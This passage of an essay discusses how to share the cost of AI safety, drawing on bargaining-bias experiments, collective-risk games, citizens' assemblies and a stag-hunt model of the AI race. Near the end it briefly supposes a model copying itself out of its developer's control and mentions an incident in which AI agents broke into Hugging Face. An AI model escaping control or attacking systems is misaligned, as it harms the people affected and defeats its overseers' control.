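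Loewenstein, Babcock and others looked for the same bias in bargaining. They gave all the students the same papers from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver who had hit him. The evidence was ambiguous. They assigned each student to a side at random, then asked what a judge would award and what settlement would be fair. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports the results of the first experiment, from 1993, which had 160 students. Those on the motorcyclist's side predicted an award $14,527 higher than those on the driver's side did, and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Both gaps are large compared with the actual award of $30,560.

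In 1995 the researchers tested whether the bias makes negotiations fail. Some students learned their side before reading the papers, and others learned it afterwards. About 28% of the first group's negotiations ended without a settlement, compared with 6% of the second group's. The students who did not yet know their side had no reason to read the evidence selectively.

The size of this effect is doubtful. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their side from the start, but the difference was much smaller. One of their statistical tests favoured there being no effect. They still consider the replication a success, and they found that how people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference in settlements.

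Experienced negotiators also show the bias. Babcock and Loewenstein asked the heads of school boards and teachers' unions in Pennsylvania to list nearby towns comparable to their own, because negotiators use such towns to set salaries. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, the school boards chose towns with low salaries and the unions chose towns with high ones. Strikes were more likely where the two lists had little in common. Negotiators dividing the cost of AI safety could similarly choose between estimates of each country's computing power.

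### What reduced the bias

The 1997 experiment tested a simple remedy by requiring half of its pairs of business students to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before negotiating. All pairs had 30 minutes to settle the motorcycle case, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. Their results counted towards their course grades.

| | Pairs with no list | Pairs who listed their weaknesses |
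|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 9 of 26 | 1 of 23 |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The result is impressive for an exercise that takes a few minutes, but later studies were less encouraging. Stark and Milyavsky gave the case to 468 students at twelve American law schools. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions of the award but not in their judgments of what was fair. The exercise did not reduce overconfidence in another study, of practising lawyers with real cases. The original students may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, because their instructions, which Stark and Milyavsky reprint, described the bias and gave $20,000 as the typical difference between the two sides' answers.

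The failure to change fairness judgments matters most for a forum on AI. A negotiator who lists the weaknesses in her position may predict a neutral judge's decision more accurately but still believe the judge would be wrong. No judge will rule on who should pay for AI safety, so negotiators mostly have to argue about fairness.

Babcock and colleagues found that teaching people about the bias did not help. People expected to see it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves. Loewenstein told Scientific American that writing an essay about the other side's point of view did not help either. Having opponents summarise each other's views, as in the 2023 debate on AI risk, is therefore unlikely to make them agree on how to share a cost.

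### How climate negotiators see each other

In 2004, researchers surveyed people involved in international climate policy about which fairness rules different parties supported. In *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, Lange, Löschel and colleagues compared the answers with estimates of what each rule would cost each party. The G77 in the table is a group of developing countries.

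| Party | Rule that most respondents, or the largest group, thought it valued most | Share who thought self-interest was an important reason |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Polluter pays (54.6%) | 62.7% |
| G77 and China | Equal emissions per person (37.9%) | 86.1% |
| Russia | Equal percentage cuts (43.6%) | 88.9% |
| United States | Equal percentage cuts (52.7%) | 93.5% |

The rules mostly suited the parties that supported them. Equal emissions per person would have been the cheapest rule for the G77 and China, and equal percentage cuts would have been the cheapest for Russia. However, just over half of the respondents thought the EU strongly supported exempting poor countries, although that would have raised its costs. The increase would have been much smaller for the EU than for the United States or Russia, so the EU could appear generous at fairly low cost.

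Respondents also judged their own side more kindly. About 52% of those from the EU thought self-interest was an important reason for the EU's position, compared with 71% of those from the G77 and China. For the position of the G77 and China, the figures were 97% among EU respondents and 75% among those from the G77 and China.

Lange and colleagues measured how people perceived each party's position, so their evidence does not show that negotiators choose a rule because it costs them less. Only 230 of the 1,695 people they contacted replied, and cynical observers may see self-interest where there is none. But a forum has to deal with perceptions too, since a delegate who thinks a principle is a disguised demand for money will treat it as one.

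### Choosing a rule before knowing your place

The philosopher John Rawls tried to remove self-interest from the choice of principles by imagining people who choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor. He argued that they would choose rules that make the worst-off people as well off as possible, in case they were among the worst-off themselves.

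The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this with groups of five students and described the work in *Choosing Justice* (1992). The students learned about several principles for dividing income, discussed them, and tried to agree unanimously on one. They drew an income class at random only after this discussion, and the principle they had chosen affected how much money they took home. This invented example shows what was at stake, assuming each person has an equal chance of each position.

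| Society | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $15,000 | $17,000 | $19,000 | $17,000 |
| B | $13,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $21,000 |
| C | $6,000 | $25,000 | $44,000 | $25,000 |

Someone who follows Rawls's principle chooses society A, because its poorest person has more than the poorest person in any other society. Someone who cares only about the average chooses C. A group can also maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and if that minimum is $12,000, it chooses B. The students could instead choose to limit the gap between rich and poor.

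The groups agreed, and the great majority chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Hardly any chose Rawls's principle. Most students were willing to risk being somewhat poorer for the chance of a higher income, but not to risk real poverty.

The result depends partly on which options participants are given. *Decisions behind the veil* describes a later experiment that added another of Rawls's principles, fair equality of opportunity. Participants widely supported both that principle and utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total benefit, and gave priority to utilitarianism. The experiments show that strangers can agree on a principle when none of them knows who will benefit, at least when the sums are small and the discussion is short, but they don't identify a single fair rule for dividing a cost.

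For AI safety, a guaranteed minimum would mean keeping the total cost as low as possible without making any country give up basic services to pay its share. That resembles an exemption for the poorest countries, and a negotiator could defend it without mentioning who caused the danger.

Real negotiators cannot forget which country they represent. Babcock and colleagues make the same point about accidents, where everyone involved knows from the beginning who hit whom. But a government that chooses a formula now for payments that start in 2036 can't be sure what it will owe, because planned data centres could considerably change each country's share of computing power.

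### A danger that people can only prevent together

In the lawsuit, one side's gain was the other's loss. AI safety is closer to a public good, so everyone is tempted to let others pay for it. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment that modeled this problem in climate policy. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the experiment's rules, which later researchers have reused many times.

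In an experiment by Milinski and colleagues, six players get €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps whatever they have not contributed. If it falls short, they all risk losing the rest of their money. The researchers told each group whether that risk was 90%, 50% or 10%.

A player who contributes €2 in every round pays a fair share of €20 and keeps €20 if the others do the same. If nobody contributes and the risk is 90%, each player has a 10% chance of keeping €40, or €4 on average.

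| Risk of losing everything if the group fails | Each player keeps if all give €20 | Each player expects if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups facing a 10% risk behaved sensibly, because they could expect to keep more by contributing nothing. The failures at 90% are more worrying, since those players lost money they could easily have saved. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out that most groups narrowly missed the target, which is the worst possible result because they paid for protection and did not get it.

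The difficulty is that players have to trust one another to contribute. If a player expects the other five to contribute €100, her €20 saves the group, but if she expects less than €80, even her whole €40 would be wasted. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which cooperating pays only if enough others cooperate.

Players also knew the exact risk, whereas nobody knows the exact risk from AI. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 debate would have placed themselves in different rows of the table, or outside it. If a forum brought them together, some members would see a reason to contribute, while others would, by their own estimates, be wasting their money.

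### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) studied a different kind of uncertainty, about how much a group has to contribute. To see why this matters, suppose we change Milinski's game so that the risk is 90%, the players decide only once, and the target is equally likely to be any amount between €60 and €180.

If everyone gives €20, the fund has an even chance of being large enough. Each player then has a 45% chance of losing the remaining €20, so she expects to keep €11. If one player gives nothing, the fund falls to €100, which has a one-in-three chance of being enough. Her risk of losing everything rises to 60%, but she has €40, so she expects to keep €16.

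| What one player expects to keep if the other five give €20 | She gives €20 | She gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The target is €120 | €20 | €4 |
| The target is between €60 and €180 | €11 | €16 |

A player who knows the target loses €16 by withholding her share, but one who doesn't know it gains €5, because her contribution would only make disaster somewhat less likely. If all six players reason this way and give nothing, each expects to keep €4. They all believe in the danger and want to prevent it, but they still end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

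In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players in groups of ten could propose a target and announce what they would contribute before deciding. When they knew that the group needed 150 units, most groups avoided disaster. When they knew only that it needed between 100 and 200, contributions collapsed, and players gave much less than they had announced. Uncertainty about how much money a disaster would cost them did not have this effect.

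In a second experiment, published in 2014, they varied the range of possible targets. Groups often succeeded when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide. The invented game has a similar threshold. If the target is between €114 and €126, everyone can give €21 and be safe. A player who gives €1 less keeps €20 but has a 7.5% risk of losing it, so on average she ends up with €18.50 instead of €19. Once the range is wider than about €17, she can expect to gain by giving less.

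These experiments suggest that governments could all accept the UN panel's warning that AI may lead to catastrophe and still fail to share the cost of preventing it, because no one knows at what level of capability, or after how little testing, the danger begins. Each developer can hope that its next model is still safe. Better science would help, but if agreements hold only when uncertainty falls below a certain level, a modest reduction could change nothing, while a slightly larger one could make an agreement hold.

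The analogy depends on AI risk having a threshold, but AI may instead become more dangerous gradually. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically that whether people can cooperate depends strongly on how risk falls as contributions rise. If every extra safety test removes a little risk, there is no threshold to find, and the incentives are closer to those in the game with an unknown target.

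### Rich players, poor players and promises

Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) added inequality to a version of Milinski's game with a 50% risk. In some groups, three players had to contribute before anyone could choose how much to give, which left them with €28 while the other three still had €40. Players in some groups could also announce twice during the game how much they intended to give, but they didn't have to keep these promises.

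| Groups that reached the target | Without announcements | With announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups per condition, chance could explain part of these differences. In the unequal groups that succeeded, richer players tended to contribute more early on, which gave poorer players a reason to continue.

A group can raise enough money and still treat its poorer members unfairly. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players started with between €20 and €60, and the poorer ones carried an unfair share of the effort. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports disproportionate contributions from the poor. A forum that judged a burden-sharing agreement only by whether it raised enough money would miss this unfairness.

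*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that players did better when they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. The improvement came from cooperative players, who kept contributing after the group had fallen behind, while committed free riders ignored the messages. Announcements worked in Tavoni's game, where everyone knew the target, but failed in Barrett and Dannenberg's when the target was uncertain. Promises seem to help only people who already have a reason to cooperate.

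### An experiment about an AI race

One recent experiment concerns AI, though its players do not divide a cost. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played companies racing in pairs to develop a technology. Each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

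The winner got a prize but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in six of nine rounds had a 60% chance of losing everything.

People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either, but their rival's behaviour did. When two players were level and one had just chosen safe development, the odds that she would now choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if her rival had just chosen unsafe development. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although that result was less consistent.

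These patterns weakly support Amodei's view that competition makes developers less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han found them after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as proof of cause and effect. In their game, the risk also threatened only the player who took it, whereas the main worry about AI is that one company's carelessness could harm everyone. That should make an AI race more dangerous than the one in the game.

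Having language models play the games instead of people would be cheaper but misleading. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), five models played Milinski's game, and four of them contributed about as much when there was no risk as when disaster was nearly certain, even though a player who contributes at zero risk only loses money.

### Rules that a forum could adopt

The experiments give a forum good reason to choose both a principle and the statistics for applying it before anyone calculates the bills. Otherwise delegates can agree that countries should pay according to their computing power and then, like the school boards and unions, choose the figures that suit them. Neutral statisticians could select the measure before they publish each country's share. This should reduce self-serving arguments, although the 2019 replication suggests that the benefit may be modest.

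Each delegation could also privately list the weaknesses in its own case before negotiations begin. This takes little effort and gives the other side nothing to use against it. The exercise is more likely to improve delegates' predictions than their sense of fairness, so the forum would still need a way to settle whatever dispute remains. Loewenstein recommends an arbitrator, because people convinced they are right expect a neutral person to agree with them. Governments might accept arbitration for the same reason, but a government that loses, unlike a student in a laboratory, can refuse to pay.

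When members don't know where the danger line is, they need a different rule. They can agree on something observable, such as a test result or a minimum amount of testing, and penalise anyone who ignores it. In the game with a target between €60 and €180, a player gained €5 by giving nothing, so a fine of €6 for giving less than €20 would remove the temptation. The players would still not know whether €120 was enough, but each would know how much to give. Barrett and Dannenberg's players discovered that merely announcing a target is not enough.

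Public pledges become more useful once there is a known obligation and a penalty, and Tavoni's results suggest that the richest members should pay first. For AI, the forum would ask the United States and the leading developers to pay before poorer countries have to. These first payers may refuse if they fear that the others will never follow, so the forum could hold their payments in a fund and return the money if too few others join by a fixed date.

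## What citizens' assemblies have decided about AI and about sharing costs

Members of a citizens' assembly discuss costs that they and their neighbours may have to pay, such as a new tax or a compulsory home renovation, whereas volunteers who fail to share a cost in an experiment lose only a few euros. According to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes such assemblies, public bodies have used them more than 600 times. Assemblies on AI have mostly discussed how people should use it, and much less who should pay to make it safe. The best evidence on how citizens divide a burden comes from a French assembly on climate change.

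### How an assembly is run

Suppose a government asks an assembly who should pay to protect the electricity grid from AI-assisted attacks. As the sponsor, the government sets the question, provides the money and promises to respond to the recommendations. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* recommends that a separate organisation run the process, so that the sponsor can't interfere. The organisers invite 2,000 to 30,000 people at random, then hold a second lottery among those who volunteer, balanced so that the final group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education or income. This method is called sortition.

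Members receive 50 to 200 pages of information, hear from experts and interest groups, and can ask for other speakers. They discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, draft recommendations and revise them several times. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* suggests requiring 75 to 80% support for a recommendation. At 80%, nine opponents could block a recommendation in an assembly of 40. Members meet for at least four full days, and national assemblies often take 15 to 25. Costs range from $47,500 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France.

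Somebody could steer the result at every step:

| Step | How somebody could steer it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Ask how to pay for faster use of AI, which leaves out whether to slow down | Let critics comment on the wording |
| Drawing the members | Offer no pay, so that mostly keen and comfortable people volunteer | Pay members and cover childcare |
| Choosing experts | Invite five who blame criminals and one who blames developers | Have people with opposing views choose the speakers |
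| Learning and discussion | Hand out one-sided papers; let confident members dominate | Publish the papers; train the facilitators |
| Drafting | Soften the wording while tidying it up | Give members the final say on the text |
| Voting | Bundle an unpopular measure with popular ones | Vote on each recommendation separately |
| The sponsor's reply | Accept the cheap recommendations and ignore the rest | Promise in advance to answer each one by a fixed date |

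The question put to an assembly and the choice of experts deserve the most suspicion, because members can challenge a biased speaker but may never notice a subject that nobody raises. DemocracyNext's *Checklist for choosing and wording the Assembly question* (2023) advises sponsors to present a dilemma without promoting a solution, and to avoid yes-or-no questions.

### Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland

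In November 2025, 40 people spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains how they were chosen. The organisers sent a questionnaire to 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people answered. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend all four days, which is about one in forty of those invited. These volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. A second lottery, which selected the participants from the volunteers, corrected much of these imbalances. It didn't balance people's opinions about AI, although the organisers had asked about these in the questionnaire.

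Members chose the subjects themselves. After hearing from experts and two members of parliament, they sorted their concerns into eight groups, reduced these to five, and wrote 20 proposals. The table lists some of the proposals.

| Issue | What the members asked for |
|---|---|
| The role of the state | A federal AI office; lasting funds for research |
| Access and education | Public training in the use of AI; more money for clubs, sport and the arts |
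| Work | A tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses; help with changing careers |
| Origin of content | A label for work made by humans; stronger copyright |
| Responsible use | An independent audit body; a task force against cybercrime |

The levy is the clearest answer to who should pay. One expert in the MIT study had put this duty on employers, whereas the Swiss members wanted to charge the provider. It isn't clear who counts as the provider. If an insurer replaces 50 employees with a chatbot that a local company built on an American model, it could be the local company or the American developer. The members did not set a rate either. Most of their other proposals would need public money, but they didn't estimate how much, so they never had to choose between a cybercrime task force and new funding for sports clubs.

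The assembly hardly dealt with severe risks. In the survey, 81% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, and 63% about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. The members proposed the cybercrime task force and, in their preamble, called for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. But they proposed nothing about testing the most capable models or slowing their development. One reason may be that Switzerland has little control over foreign developers. Another may be the choice of topics, since the organisers, in their account of the talks, mention the history of AI, its energy use, data security and Swiss projects, but not loss of control.

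The sponsor also had an interest in the outcome. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk, which covered Swiss AI initiatives. The members later asked for lasting research funds and named EPFL as a possible recipient, along with Apertus, a language model EPFL helped build. They may well have been sincere, since 57% of survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Still, it would have been wiser to have someone from outside EPFL give the introductory talk.

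### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has held several deliberative polls, in which people rate fixed proposals, learn about and discuss them, and then rate them again. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should treat their users. They talked by video in small groups moderated by software. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) compared the participants with a control group of 1,108 people who answered the surveys but did not deliberate.

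The table shows changes in average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column gives the participants' change minus the control group's, which is the best estimate of the deliberation's effect.

| Proposal | Country | Participants | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Use past conversations without telling the user | United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
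| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | Spain | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling the user | Germany | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.19 |

The German row shows why a control group matters. Participants turned against humanlike chatbots that don't identify themselves, but the control group, which had not deliberated, changed its views nearly as much.

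Chang and colleagues made 144 such comparisons and found 30 statistically significant differences: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven. The forum therefore changed some opinions, but most ratings moved little more than they would have without it. The two groups may also have differed from the start. Only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusually open to persuasion.

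*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) criticises deliberative polls for making participants choose from a restricted set of options. Unlike the Swiss members, Meta's participants could not invent a levy. Meta's forum covered privacy, offensive jokes and romance, but not catastrophic risk or the cost of safety.

It is hard to know how much the participants influenced Meta. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits them with helping to shape some of the company's "most foundational choices" about AI products. Over 70% of participants in every country wanted chatbots to offer friendly companionship but not romance, yet in August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine and removed those passages. It had already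 promised to disclose more about how it uses the forums' results, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

Other companies have since joined in. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a November 2025 event with Microsoft, PayPal and three other firms, at which 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents. Participants were wary of using agents for high-risk medical or financial tasks, but were more willing to do so if the user had to give final approval.

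### Other forums on AI, and one on nuclear power

Ireland may be the next country to hold a national assembly on AI. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), a jury of 24 people met in late 2024 and made 25 recommendations on AI in healthcare, including strong regulation. A parliamentary committee then proposed a full citizens' assembly and repeated the proposal in June 2026, as Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. Britain is at an earlier stage. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day assembly of 99 stakeholders (people with a particular interest in the subject) in 2026, which led to a similar proposal.

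*Gen(Z)AI*, by Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues, describes a seven-month youth assembly in Canada with 100 participants aged 17 to 23. An American poll in October 2025 came closer to addressing who should bear the burdens. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 254 people, 52 of them in a separate Colorado group, discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that help make decisions about people, including the legal duties of the companies that develop such systems and of those that use them.

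Some opinions on these subjects are easier to change than others. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that at a December 2024 workshop in Taiwan, 53.1% of participants changed their position on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, but only 30.0% changed their position on whether to leave AI's effects on industry to the market. The second question is largely about who should bear the cost of change, and people may hold firmer political views on it.

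South Korea set a precedent for involving citizens in a decision about a dangerous technology. In 2017 the government asked 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, on which the country had already spent a great deal. The organisers surveyed them before they received any information, after they studied the arguments, and after a three-day meeting. In the final survey, nearly 60% chose to finish the reactors, and the government agreed within days. DemocracyNext advises against this kind of yes-or-no question, but it left the government very little room to reinterpret the answer. The real meeting also seems hard to replace with a simulation. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested AI agents built from the participants' survey answers, and the agents did not reproduce the changes in opinion.

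More recently, 50 randomly chosen residents of a Seoul district deliberated on climate policy while AI sorted comments from other citizens, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*.

### How French citizens divided the cost of cutting emissions

In 2018 the French government planned to raise a tax on fuel. The increase would have been hardest on people with modest incomes who depended on their cars, and many of them joined the yellow vest protests, which lasted for months. The government dropped the increase. President Emmanuel Macron then set up the Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose 150 members, chosen by lot, had to propose ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations.

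The members met in seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and made 149 proposals. They combined obligations and charges with help for people who could not afford them, and did not try to revive the fuel tax increase. For example, they wanted to make owners renovate energy-wasting homes by 2040, with more public aid for poorer households. Without aid, a €30,000 renovation would cost a household earning €30,000 a full year's income, but would cost one earning €100,000 less than four months' income. They also proposed food vouchers for the poorest and a levy on companies that pay large dividends.

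This table compares five of their proposals with what the government and parliament did.

| What the members proposed | Who would bear most of the burden | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory renovation of energy-wasting homes by 2040 | Owners, and taxpayers through the aid | A gradual ban on letting the worst homes, but no general duty to renovate |
| A tax on cars heavier than 1,400 kg | Buyers of heavy cars | A tax on cars heavier than 1,800 kg |
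| No domestic flights where a train takes under four hours | Airlines and their passengers | A limit of two and a half hours |
| A 4% levy on dividends at companies paying out over €10 million | Large companies and their shareholders | Macron rejected it |
| A motorway speed limit of 110 km/h instead of 130 | Everyone who drives on motorways | Macron rejected it |

Macron initially accepted all but three proposals, one of which would have changed the preamble to the constitution. Parliament passed a climate law in July 2021, but ministers had already weakened or dropped many of the measures. In March 2021, the news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up about 10% of the proposals unchanged, altered 37% and rejected 53%. The government counted many more as adopted because it included measures adopted only in part. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government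 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken up their proposals and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring France closer to the target.

Some of these changes were reasonable, since parliament has a right to disagree and 150 people can make mistakes. Only about 60% of the members had supported the lower speed limit, too few to meet DemocracyNext's threshold. But a sponsor that picks the proposals it likes can change who bears the cost. A member may have accepted a costly duty on homeowners because large companies would pay a levy as well. If the government keeps the duty and drops the levy, it removes the member's reason for agreeing. An assembly could reduce this problem by marking which proposals depend on each other, and the sponsor could promise to name another payer whenever it rejects a source of money.

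The French members had two advantages that an assembly on AI would lack. Scientists had already established what causes climate change, and the government had given the members a numerical target for cutting emissions. They could argue about which cuts were fair without first deciding whether emissions were dangerous. Members of an AI assembly would hear some experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and others put it at 20%, and nobody could tell them how much safety to aim for.

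### What to ask citizens and what to leave to specialists

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes that citizens state what a society values and how much risk it will tolerate, while specialists diagnose technical incidents. An assembly usually meets over weeks or months, but engineers may have only hours to find out why a model is attacking other computers. The engineers may also need details that would help other attackers if made public.

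In an emergency, officials would act within limits that citizens had helped set. For example, a regulator might be allowed to take a data centre offline for 72 hours but need parliament's approval to extend the shutdown. Afterwards, an assembly would review whether officials and institutions had acted legitimately.

This arrangement works well for factual questions, such as which agent entered which computer, but less well when investigators have to name the main cause. After the break-in at Hugging Face, they might have blamed the way OpenAI trained its agents, its failure to confine them, or Hugging Face's own defences. All three explanations could be true, and each would put the burden in a different place. An engineer who names the fault that is cheapest to fix as the main cause is already giving cost priority over blame.

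Values also affect how much evidence a specialist asks for. Suppose a regulator suspects that a model has copied itself out of its developer's control. Shutting down the service would cost $200 million and, if the suspicion is right, prevent $1 billion of harm. On average, the shutdown is worth its cost if the suspicion has more than a 20% chance of being right, because 0.2 × $1 billion = $200 million. If people value the harm at $10 billion, perhaps because it would fall on hospital patients, the threshold drops to 2%. A specialist who thinks the chance is 10% and reports that there is "not enough evidence" has valued the harm at $1 billion, possibly without noticing.

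The Swiss levy raises a similar problem. An economist would have to decide whether AI caused the job losses at the insurer, which means comparing them with what would have happened without AI. If the firm would otherwise have moved the same jobs abroad, the economist might say AI caused no additional losses. The employees could reasonably reply that the provider still profited from replacing them.

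Xiyue's division is therefore a good starting point, but specialists shouldn't hand over a single finished diagnosis. Air accident investigators separate finding causes from assigning blame, which they leave to courts. AI investigators could list every point where someone could have intervened to stop an incident, what intervening would have cost, and how confident they are that it would have worked. Citizens could then judge who should have acted. They could also set the shutdown threshold in advance, by deciding how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing a real escape.

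Secrecy is harder to deal with. An assembly can't properly review an official's conduct if it isn't allowed to see what the official knew. A few members could get confidential access, but the others would have to trust them.

### Judging one AI system at a time

In *Deciding How to Respond* (August 2025), the South African researcher Fourie proposes a framework for judging a single AI system. It brings five groups into one process: policymakers, people affected by the system, independent experts, the system's developers, and interpreters, who explain technical points and help affected people express their views.

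The process has three stages, which Fourie calls spaces. Suppose a health ministry uses it to consider a chatbot that gives advice in rural clinics.

- In the coordinative space, officials and representatives of affected people, experts and developers set the scope, the rules and the standards of evidence. They also agree on what to do if there is no consensus.
- In the communicative space, all the groups discuss how the chatbot affects what people are able to do and which options are open to them. They might conclude that it "clearly enables" better health but has mixed effects on nurses' work. They record the arguments on each side.
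- In the decision space, facilitators check whether everyone followed the rules, and interpreters check whether the record is fair. The decision-makers then apply the agreed rule and publish their reasons with any dissenting views. They could choose anything from a guide for users to a binding restriction.

Fourie focuses on benefits because most AI regulation focuses on risks, and intends the framework to complement risk assessments. This makes it useful for discussing the cost of safety. If the ministry banned the chatbot, patients would lose its advice, and the record would describe that loss. But the judgments are in words, so nobody could use them to calculate compensation.

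The choice of participants is a weakness. Affected people join by answering an open invitation, which favours organised groups over a patient who has never heard of the process. Choosing them by lot would help. Developers also help to set the rules and take part in the final stage, despite their obvious interest in the decision about their own product. The other participants need to learn what developers know, but developers could tell them without having a say in the verdict.

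Fourie reports no trial of the framework, so it is hard to say how often the groups would agree. Fourie uses the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as starting points for the discussion but deliberately leaves out the one on international partnership, which covers finance and the transfer of technology between countries. So if the ministry's decision led the developer to withdraw the chatbot from clinics in a neighbouring country, the patients there would have no obvious place in the discussion.

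## Proposals for a worldwide assembly on the pace of AI

A worldwide citizens' assembly could include people whom Fourie's framework leaves out, such as the patients in the neighbouring country. In September 2026 Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first minister of digital affairs, proposed that such an assembly set the pace of the most powerful AI. In their essay, published eleven days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, they argue that the race will continue even if the companies' heads agree with him.

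### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Landemore and Tang see a race between companies inside a race between the United States and China. They think both are closer to stag hunts than to prisoner's dilemmas, which is what commentators often call them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only when he stops believing that the others will stay. The climate game was similar, because a player's €20 helped only if the others paid too. In AI, the stag is progress slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gains by racing on.

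In these invented examples, higher numbers are better and the first number in each cell is A's.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The two games differ only in what a side gets by racing while the other holds back, which is 3 in the stag hunt and 5 in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, A does best by copying B. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A should hold back if p is above two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back, because it gets 5 instead of 4.

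With more players, each needs more trust in the others. Suppose a company has four rivals, any one of which could spoil a slowdown by racing. If each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the rest, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Even though the company trusts each rival, this is just below the two-thirds chance that would justify holding back under the payoffs in the first table, so it should race.

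### Does the AI race fit?

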